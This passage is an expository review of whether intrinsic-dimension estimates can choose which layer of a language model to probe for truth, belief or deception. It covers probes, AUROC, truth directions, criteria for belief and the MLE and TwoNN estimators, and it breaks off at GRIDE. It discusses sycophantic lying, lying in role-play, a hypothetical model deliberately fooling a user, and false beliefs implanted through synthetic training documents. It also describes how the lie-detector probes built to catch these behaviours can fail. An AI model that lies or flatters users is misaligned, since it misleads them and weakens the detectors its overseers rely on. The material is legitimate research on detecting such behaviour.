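# Can representation geometry locate where a language model stores what it believes?

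## Layers, activations, probes and the idea of intrinsic dimension

A large language model is a program that predicts text by processing it in a fixed number of successive steps, called layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every piece of text it has taken in. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to use those numbers to detect, for example, whether the statement the model has just processed is true or whether the answer it is producing is deceptive. A probe usually reads a single layer, so researchers studying a 32-layer model have to choose which of the 32 layers to probe.

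The choice of layer can decide the result. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" about a simple factual statement. When the model was told to be honest, the probes were right 49.5% of the time at layer 1, no better than guessing, 52.1% at layer 8, 77.2% at layer 16 and 64.6% at layer 32. A researcher who tested only layer 8 might well have reported that probes couldn't predict the model's answer.

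The safe way to choose a layer is to train a probe at every layer and pick the one where the probe performs best. This requires labelled examples and has to be repeated for each new question or model. Several research groups have tried to avoid this work by using geometry. They treat the activations at a layer as a cloud of points and measure its shape, especially its intrinsic dimension, hoping that the shape alone will show which layer to read.

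### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that length is 4,096. The vectors then go through the layers one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts compute an adjustment and add it to the vector already there. A token's vector is thus a running sum, which *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

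$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \Delta^{(0)} + \Delta^{(1)} + \dots + \Delta^{(\ell-1)}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and each $\Delta$ is what one layer added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer; "hidden state" and "representation" usually mean the same thing. Some studies measure a layer's adjustment on its own instead of the running total, and the two can behave quite differently.

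Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) point out in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* that the vector has the same number of entries at every layer, which makes layers easier to compare. Comparing across models is harder because they have different numbers of layers, so papers often give a layer's depth, its position as a percentage of the total, instead of its number. For example, layer 16 of 32 is at 50% depth.

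A sentence of ten tokens has ten activations at every layer, so researchers must also choose which token to study. Most studies use the last one, because attention in these models runs in one direction only, and a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. For example, the activation at "Paris" in "The city of Paris is in France." cannot reflect whether the sentence is true, because the country has not yet appeared. The activation at the final full stop can draw on the whole sentence. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, give another reason to use the last token: the model decodes its vector to predict what comes next.

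### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect statements whose labels they already know, run each through the model and save the last token's activation at one layer. The model itself stays unchanged. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use about the simplest probe there is. They subtract the average activation of the training set, multiply each of the 4,096 coordinates by a weight, add up the results and squeeze the total into a number between 0 and 1:

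$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the centred activation and $w$ is the list of weights. Training adjusts $w$ until true statements tend to score high and false ones low. The probe is linear, meaning that it divides the space with a flat boundary. $w$ is perpendicular to that boundary and points from the false side to the true side. Poulis and his co-authors call $w$ the truth direction of the layer. Each layer has its own $w$, so testing 32 layers means training 32 probes.

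A probe is judged by its score on statements outside its training set. Long and colleagues trained each probe on 5,000 examples and tested it on another 5,000. They held out a whole topic at a time so that a probe could not succeed by memorising words.

Accuracy, the share of statements classified correctly, depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". Many studies therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six statements correctly.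 If all the scores are halved, they all fall below the cut-off and accuracy drops to three in six, but the AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means that the detector ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about which country a city is in. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. A researcher who picked the earliest layer with a top score on the original test set would therefore have picked a probe that fails on negated statements.

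A probe can also score well because of the prompt's wording. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe trained on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts will derail the model's response. Its best balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.87. The same probe trained on a much smaller model that never produced such responses still reached 0.72, because the derailing prompts were more ambiguous. Only the difference of 0.15 could be specific to the large model, and perhaps not all of it is, since the larger model may simply represent the same prompt in more detail.

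Even a clean probe result shows only that information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can extract it from the activation. Determining whether the model uses that information requires intervening on the activations.

### How the best layer moves

The choice of layer sometimes matters little. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) probed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for its next move in a grid maze, and accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. The simple probe from Long and colleagues also reached a plateau, scoring between 73.6% and 77.2% at every layer from 14 to 20. Its scores varied by three to six points between training runs, so layer 16 is not clearly the best. The drop at the last layer also depends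 on the probe. A second type, built to separate the answer from the effect of negation, scored 82.6% at layer 16 and still scored 81.6% at layer 32.

So a selection rule only has to pick a layer on the plateau, not the exact peak. This is still difficult because the plateau's location varies.

The best layer for a probe depends on the model, the task and the label. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model of similar size, the simple probe of Long and colleagues reached only 62.0% at layer 16, against 80.1% at layer 29. Poulis and colleagues found that, even within one model, probes for simple facts worked from early or middle layers, while probes for the correctness of sums worked only much later. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for whether an answer was correct did best in the middle of the network, whereas the probe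 for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers kept improving down to the deepest layer.

Researchers commonly read the middle layer by default. This requires no search and is often close to the best choice, but it selects the same layer for every question. A full sweep adapts to the question but requires one probe for every combination of layer and token position. For ten positions in a 32-layer model, that is 320 probes.

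Labelling answers can take more work than training the probes used to choose a layer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Training one quick probe at each of 32 layers took them about 30 seconds per dataset, while estimating the intrinsic dimension of all the layers took 10 seconds. But the probes also needed 10,000 labelled answers for each set of questions, and a second language model had to judge every answer that did not match the reference word for word. Labelling is harder still for deception, because someone must first establish that the model was deceiving anyone. Avoiding this work would be reason enough to use a rule that needs no labels, provided it chose good layers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROC of probes on the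 same model ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, depending on which of seven selection rules had picked the layer.

The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues show that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often keeps writing after it has answered, and may repeat itself, go off topic, or answer no and then conclude yes a few sentences later. When they read the activation at the end of the first sentence instead of the end of the whole output, average AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.88. For a Mistral model that tends to stop after one sentence, it rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. Comparisons between layers therefore mean little unless they use the same token.

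*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) needs no rule for choosing a layer because it feeds a classifier the activations from all layers, but this approach doesn't identify where in the model the information is.

### Intrinsic dimension

An ink dot on a loosely curled sheet of paper can be located with three numbers that give its position in the room, or with only two that give its position along and across the sheet. The dots lie on a two-dimensional surface bent through three-dimensional space, so their intrinsic dimension is two, however tightly the sheet is curled. A method that looks only for straight directions would count three, because the curl spreads the dots along all three axes of the room.

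The same idea applies to activations. If we feed a model 10,000 short passages and keep the last token's activation at one layer, we get a cloud of 10,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The intrinsic dimension (ID) of the cloud is the number of independent directions in which it varies locally. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) describes it as the effective number of degrees of freedom in the data. Estimators compute the ID from the distances between each point and its near neighbours.

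The estimates are low, usually roughly 10 to 40 for activations with about 4,096 coordinates. Cheng and colleagues found values on the order of ten in all five models they measured at that width. Joshi and colleagues studied 28 models with vectors of 768 to 4,096 coordinates, and their estimates were mostly between 5 and 37.

ID is a property of a cloud of activations, so it depends on which texts went into the cloud, and a single activation does not have one. (Local intrinsic dimension gives a value for one point, but that value is estimated from the point's neighbours.) ID also contains no information about labels. If the dots on the curled sheet were coloured red for false and blue for true, the colours might sit on opposite halves, where a probe could separate them easily, or they might be thoroughly mixed, but the sheet would have two dimensions either way. Similarly, Wang and colleagues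 found that moving to the end of the first sentence made their probes much better but barely changed the ID at the selected layers.

### The proposal

If ID cannot directly measure whether true and false statements are separated, any link between ID and a good probing layer has to be indirect. The proposed link is the kind of processing a layer does. The curve of estimated ID across layers typically rises in the early layers and falls later, sometimes with a second peak near the end. Cheng and colleagues interpret the main peak as the stage at which a model first completes an abstract analysis of its input, one that covers grammar and meaning and leaves behind surface details such as sentence length. If truth becomes readable at about the same stage, the peak would indicate which layer to probe. Wang and colleagues use this idea as a rule and probe for hallucinations at the curve's first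 substantial peak.

The argument fails if the peak does not mark abstract meaning, or if truth becomes readable elsewhere, as the late-emerging probes for arithmetic suggest it sometimes does. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, where they argue that the curve does not track the true dimension of the activations.

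To judge the proposal, we first have to decide what would count as finding a belief. We then have to work out how to estimate ID, what distorts the estimate, whether the curve measures dimension, and what its peaks and valleys mark. We need those answers before we can ask how well geometry picks layers for truth and deception probes, how far the answer carries over from one model to another, and how to test a choice of layer before relying on it.

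## What would count as finding a belief: correctness, knowledge, intent and storage

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) open *The Confidence Manifold* with this example and ask whether the model internally registers the error. The statement is false, because the capital is Canberra, but the model could give the same reply by mistake, as a lie, or because the user wanted a wrong answer.

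A researcher who wants to train a probe on such replies has to label them. The label could record whether the statement is true, whether the answer is correct, whether the model takes the statement to be true, or whether it intends to mislead. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the labels come out like this:

| Situation | Reply | Statement true? | Answer correct? | Model takes it to be true? | Intent to mislead? |
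|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training left the model with the wrong capital | Sydney | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model has the right capital and is trying to fool the user | Sydney | No | No | No | Yes |
| The model has the right capital and the user asked for a wrong answer | Sydney | No | No | No | No |
| Training left the model with the wrong capital and it is trying to fool the user | Canberra | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

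Truth and correctness are different properties, although they match in every row. If the user had asked for Australia's largest city, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would be the wrong answer even though it is true.

Both of those labels are easy to assign because they can be checked in an atlas. But all three Sydney replies get the same labels, so training on them doesn't reward a probe for distinguishing a mistaken model from a lying one. The Canberra reply presents the opposite problem. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement that the model believes to be false, and they note that such a statement can be objectively true. They train probes to detect knowing falsehoods regardless of intent, so the probes aren't meant to detect a model that misleads people with statements it believes to be true. Long and colleagues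 used another label, the answer that the model was about to give.

### Establishing what a model takes to be true

A model's beliefs have to be inferred, because no reference source lists them. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The model's input may clearly establish the fact, for example through a search result naming Canberra as Australia's capital. The model may give the answer reliably once researchers remove whatever was pushing it toward a different one. Or it may have learned to predict training text that it could not have predicted well without absorbing the fact.

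In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) study sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They first ask the model a science question with no extra context, so that it is under no pressure to agree with the user. They then ask again, adding a biography in which the user claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, they count the new answer as a lie.

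Role-play makes this harder, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist will say that the Moon landing was filmed on a set. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define belief by the model's "default" character, the helpful assistant. They sample five answers from the assistant and treat a consistent stance as its belief. They count anything the model says in another character that contradicts this stance as a lie, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever produced it. They also discard every question that the assistant gets wrong, so belief and truth always match in their data.

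Some evidence suggests that role-play leaves a model's internal state mostly unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to play historical characters such as Darwin. They used truth probes to score false claims that people of the characters' time accepted, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The trained models answered questions about their identity in character 98.4% of the time, but the training raised the scores of the false claims by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not track belief itself but something close to it, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

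Researchers can separate belief from truth by giving a model a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on 40,000 invented documents that all assumed a false claim, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Truth probes trained on general knowledge then mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. The probes therefore tracked what the model had learned, even when that was false.

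But the probes gave much the same result without any training, when a persuasive prompt told the model that the false fact was true. Prompted models often dropped the claim when someone challenged it, whereas the trained models usually defended it. A truth probe therefore can't show on its own how firmly a model holds a claim. Slocum and colleagues also check whether the model relies on the claim in loosely related tasks and whether it keeps the claim when someone argues against it.

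### Truth directions

Much of this work builds on *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, half of them false. When they plotted the two larger models' activations along the two directions of greatest variance, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups.

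To find where the model represents a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto. If a swap pushed the model towards "TRUE", that activation influenced the answer. The influential activations were at the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop) and the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the activations at the end of the statement probably represent its truth. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they read the activation at the full stop in layer 15.

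Their simplest probe needs no iterative training. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The direction generalized across topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to test whether such a direction only separates likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model rates "France" as the most likely country, so the likely ending makes the statement false. On sets of this kind, probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones, so the direction must track more than likelihood.

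The direction also changes with depth. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and negated statements separated along the opposite one. Deeper in the model the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers still they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent how closely a city is associated with a country, and the later ones something nearer to truth. That may also be why the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues ranked negated statements the wrong way round.

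Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not tell "true" from "commonly believed". They also set aside cases where a model follows an instruction to answer wrongly, and von Klinski and colleagues show that this omission matters. In one of their tests, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe built on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements had an AUROC of 0.070 on this test, meaning it nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher. A version adapted to conversations scored 0.105. Adding training examples in which the instructions demand a false answer raised the score to 1.000.

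### Four standards for calling a state a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed, because true beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success. Truth probes easily meet this standard on simple facts, but many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable test set. The same problem can mislead the choice of layer. When von Klinski and colleagues picked layers by accuracy on held-out training data, two of the eight published probes they tested landed on layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer model.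 With role-play data, those two probes landed on layers 22 and 36.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a high score, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and rewording a sentence should not change its score. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested truth probes that scored above 80% on common facts, and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark found that training on negated statements helps with this particular failure. We can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but coherent beliefs must reflect that it is one or the other. Coherence alone is still too weak a test, because a probe that tracks what most people believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks what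 is true.

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but the AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. In another test set, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expects falsehoods and a true statement counts as the lie. A probe for plain truth should score near 0 on this set, because its labels are reversed, and a probe for honesty in context should score near 1, but these probes again scored close to 0.55.

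A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues infer that a probe can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists, because narrow training data may not reveal it. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that the same activations contain directions that work across all domains, a few domains or only one. To isolate the fully general and the domain-specific directions, they repeatedly fitted a probe, deleted its direction from the activations and fitted another. The hypothesis explains why some studies report a universal truth direction and others report separate ones. But the general direction has to rank false statements above true ones in the dishonest-person set and true above false in the other sets, so it can't be tracking truth alone.

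They could also predict which probes would transfer. For two probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, they computed

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the cosine of the angle between the directions, with more weight on directions in which the activations vary a lot. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Geometry can thus be very informative about truth probes, but this measure needs the probe directions, and those come from labels.

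Herrmann and Levinstein allow that beliefs about different kinds of sentence might be found at different layers. They would still count the decoding as uniform if we had a theory of where to look for each kind. A good layer-selection rule would supply part of that theory.

The use criterion requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the truth direction to the activations of a false statement often made the model label it true. The evidence is weaker for the most general directions. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along their most general direction, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas most single-domain directions raised it.

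Truth probes therefore partly meet the standards. They are accurate and fairly coherent for simple facts, and some find directions that the model uses. They don't meet the uniformity standard when the model is sycophantic or role-playing, which is when a researcher would most want to know what it believes.

### Three senses of "stored"

"Where does the model store the fact that Canberra is the capital?" could be a question about its weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. It could also ask at which layers a probe can decode the fact while the model processes a sentence about Canberra, or which activations later layers use to produce the answer. These places can differ because information in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. For a probe direction $w$,

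$$w\cdot h^{(20)} = w\cdot h^{(12)} + w\cdot\Delta^{(12)} + \dots + w\cdot\Delta^{(19)}$$

If true and false statements already differ along $w$ at layer 12, and the next eight layers barely change that component, the same probe will work at layer 20, even if none of those eight layers did anything related to truth. The information may also originate before the first layer where a probe succeeds, because attention can copy what earlier layers computed at another token.

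Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding a fact in the activations reveals which weights to change. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. To locate a fact they used causal tracing. They scrambled the subject of the prompt with random noise, so that the model lost the answer, and then restored the original values at one token over a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

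$$\frac{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{noise, restored}) - p(\text{answer}\mid\text{noise})}{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{original}) - p(\text{answer}\mid\text{noise})}$$

They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and found that edits did not work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

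Average edit success exceeded 96% at every layer tested but the last, which may have been too high for the test to be informative. Hase and colleagues also repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and with different goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so, which would let an edit at one layer override what others contribute.

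The result may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept succeeding well past the layers where tracing effects were large. These correlations use averages per layer, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

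Decodability may be enough for someone who only wants to monitor a model. A probe at layer 20 can be a good detector even if the information arose at layer 12 and the relevant weights lie elsewhere. But the probe's success does not show that the model stores its beliefs at layer 20.

### What a measure without labels can single out

Intrinsic dimension faces a further difficulty, because it ignores labels. Let $X_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$, $\hat d$ the estimator and $y$ the labels. A rule $r$ based on the ID curve and the best probe layer are then

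$$\ell_{\text{ID}} = r\big(\hat d(X_1),\dots,\hat d(X_L)\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{best}}(y) = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\text{AUROC}(X_\ell, y)$$

The ID curve is computed from the activations, without the labels. If we label 1,000 sentences about cities for truth, for continent and for whether their tone is favourable, the best layer may be different for each label. But the sentences give only one ID curve, so the rule chooses the same layer for all three. Unless the three plateaus overlap, that layer must be wrong for at least one label.

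Changing the sentences can change the curve, so a researcher could use pairs that differ only in truth, hoping the curve would then reflect truth more closely. But building such pairs requires knowing which sentences are true, and the method was attractive because it didn't require that.

The truth signal is also small. Cho and colleagues could capture the difference between correct and incorrect answers in two to eight dimensions, and the difference was mainly a shift in the average activation. If half the points in a 20-dimensional cloud shift sideways, each half still has 20 dimensions, and so do the two together. If the halves end up far apart, each point's nearest neighbours come from its own half and the estimated dimension does not change. If they partly overlap, the estimate may rise a little. A graded signal could add a few dimensions, but other changes between layers are much larger.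 Cho and colleagues estimated 20 to 55 dimensions in early layers and only 8 to 12 at the best probe layer. The arrival of a truth signal cannot explain that fall, because it could only raise the estimate.

A defender of the geometric approach can accept all of this, because the curve only has to mark the stage at which abstract content in general becomes available, not identify that content. Truth, topic and tone might all become readable at around the same depth, in which case researchers could probe for all of them at one layer. They would still need labels to train each probe, but not to choose the layer.

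This claim is about how language models tend to process text, so only experiments can settle it. If it is true, the same feature of the ID curve should fall near the best layers for many unrelated labels, in many models. There is already some evidence against a single best depth for all labels. Probes for sums emerge late, and Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated in later layers when the sentences were logically more complex. The ID curve could still help if it also shifted to later layers for those harder sentences.

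## How to estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer

To find out whether the ID curve does shift in that way, a researcher first has to compute one. Cheng and colleagues set out a procedure that Schulte and Rügamer largely follow. It has seven steps:

1. Choose the inputs. Cheng and colleagues took 20-token passages from three collections: novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code, books and papers. A passage could stop in mid-sentence, but no passage could appear twice. (Two identical passages have identical activations, and a distance of zero breaks any method that divides by it.) When they tried passages of 128 tokens with two of the models, the results were very similar.
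2. Choose the token, usually the last one.
3. Run each passage through the model and save that token's activation at every layer, which gives one table of activations per layer. The widely used `transformers` software library returns these vectors under the name `hidden_states`. Schulte and Rügamer leave the last layer out of most of their plots, because a normalization step that the model applies only there changes the activations drastically.
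4. At each layer, measure the straight-line distance from every point to its nearest neighbours. Two passages can be neighbours at one layer and far apart at another, so this step starts afresh each time.
5. Convert the distances into an estimate of ID.
6. Repeat on separate samples. Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 passages from each collection, split them into five sets of 10,000 and made an estimate for each set.
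7. Plot the average estimate against the layer, with a band showing how much the sets differ.

Only step 5 needs mathematics. There are many estimators, and *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) warns that there is little guidance on how to use them reliably. Work on neural networks mostly uses MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE, which all start from the same idea.

### Counting neighbours

Imagine a flat sheet evenly covered with dots. If we draw a circle around one dot and then double its radius, the area quadruples, and so does the average number of dots inside. In a room evenly filled with dots, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows as

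$$N(r) \approx c\, r^{d}$$

where $c$ depends on how densely the points are packed. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the count by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. We can therefore work out $d$ from how quickly the neighbours accumulate.

We don't know $c$, and it varies from one part of the cloud to another. It cancels out, however, if we compare two distances measured from the same point. Suppose that a point's $k$-th nearest neighbour is at distance $T_k$. The $k-1$ closer neighbours are scattered through the ball of radius $T_k$, and the chance that any one of them lies within a smaller distance $r$ is

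$$P(\text{distance} < r) = \left(\frac{r}{T_k}\right)^{d}$$

The estimators measure how nearly equal the distances from a point to its neighbours are, because these distances become more nearly equal as the dimension rises. Of the neighbours closer than the $k$-th, half are more than 71% as far away as the $k$-th in two dimensions, and more than 93% as far in ten.

This calculation assumes that the points are spread evenly within the ball and that the surface they lie on is nearly flat there. The density can vary across the cloud as long as it is roughly constant around each point.

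### The maximum likelihood estimator

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, chose the value of $d$ that makes the observed distances most probable. It follows from the formula above that the logarithm of $T_k/T_j$, where $T_j$ is the distance to a randomly chosen closer neighbour, is $1/d$ on average. The estimate at a point $x$ is therefore the average of these logarithms, turned upside down:

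$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1) + \log(T_k/T_2) + \dots + \log(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

This is the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE). Its estimate is slightly too high when $k$ is small, and putting $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ on top of the fraction corrects this.

The estimate at a single point has a standard deviation of about $d/\sqrt{k-3}$, so if the true dimension is 10 and we use 20 neighbours, it will typically be off by about 2.4. Levina and Bickel therefore averaged over all the points and over every $k$ from 10 to 20. Most researchers now average the reciprocals $1/\hat d_k(x)$ and invert the result, as David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2005. Points whose neighbours happen to be almost equally far away give very large estimates, and averaging the reciprocals limits their influence.

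Levina and Bickel also tested the method on a case where the answer is roughly known. They used 698 pictures of an artificial face, each 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, the same length as a Llama activation. Only the lighting and the face's vertical and horizontal orientation changed, which suggests a dimension of three. The MLE gave 4.3. They considered this reasonable because representing the poses of a turning head in flat pictures takes more than one basic image.

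### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, used only each point's two nearest neighbours. The smaller the neighbourhood, the less the density and curvature can change within it. Their method, TwoNN, needs one number from each point, the ratio of the second distance to the first:

$$\mu = \frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

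The ratio exceeds some value $m$ whenever the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/m$, and by the formula for the ball this has probability $m^{-d}$. The ratios therefore have the density

$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

Doubling every distance leaves $\mu$ unchanged, so we can compare layers even if the activations at one are much longer than at another.

Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give the maximum likelihood estimate for $n$ points as

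$$\hat d = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mu_i}$$

Here is a calculation with invented distances for eight prompts at one layer:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour | Second neighbour | Ratio $\mu$ | $\log \mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.05 | 1.01 | 0.0100 |
| B | 4.00 | 4.08 | 1.02 | 0.0198 |
| C | 5.00 | 5.20 | 1.04 | 0.0392 |
| D | 6.00 | 6.30 | 1.05 | 0.0488 |
| E | 5.00 | 5.40 | 1.08 | 0.0770 |
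| F | 4.00 | 4.44 | 1.11 | 0.1044 |
| G | 5.00 | 5.80 | 1.16 | 0.1484 |
| H | 4.00 | 5.20 | 1.30 | 0.2624 |

The logarithms add up to 0.71, so the estimate is 7/0.71, or about 9.9. Eight points are far too few for a precise estimate. The formula from Denti and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 20.3. With 10,000 points and the same average logarithm, the interval would shrink to about 2% either side of the estimate.

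Prompt H alone supplies more than a third of the total, which shows how much a single large ratio can matter. Facco and colleagues handle this by fitting a line. The share of ratios no larger than $\mu$ should be $F(\mu) = 1-\mu^{-d}$, and rearranging this gives

$$-\log\big(1-F(\mu)\big) = d\,\log\mu$$

They sort the ratios, plot the left side against $\log\mu$ and fit a straight line through the origin. The line's slope is the estimated dimension. They leave the largest 10% of the ratios out of the fit because these often come from points in sparse regions where the density is not constant.

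They tested this trimming on sets of 2,500 points. For points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube, the estimate was 14.09 without trimming and 13.91 with it. For a curled-up sheet, it was 2.01 either way, so the curling did not distort the estimate. But for a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05 without trimming and 22.16 with it. Two papers that report TwoNN estimates may therefore have treated outliers quite differently.

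### Why small changes in distance matter

Half of the ratios exceed the value of $m$ for which $m^{-d} = 1/2$, so the median ratio is

$$\mu_{\text{median}} = 2^{1/d}$$

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) rearranges this to get a shortcut, $d = \log 2/\log \mu$, where $\mu$ is the median. The median in the table is 1.065, halfway between 1.05 and 1.08, so the shortcut gives 11.0.

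The median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the nearest neighbour's is about 1.072 in ten dimensions, 1.035 in twenty and 1.017 in forty. Moving the second neighbour less than 4% closer is therefore enough to double the estimate from ten to twenty. Estimates for language models are about this size, so small changes in the distances between near neighbours can substantially change the height of the curve.

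### GRIDE

Denti and colleagues extended TwoNN to larger neighbourhoods. Their estimator, GRIDE (the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), divides the distance to a point's $2k$-th neighbour by the distance to its $k$-th:

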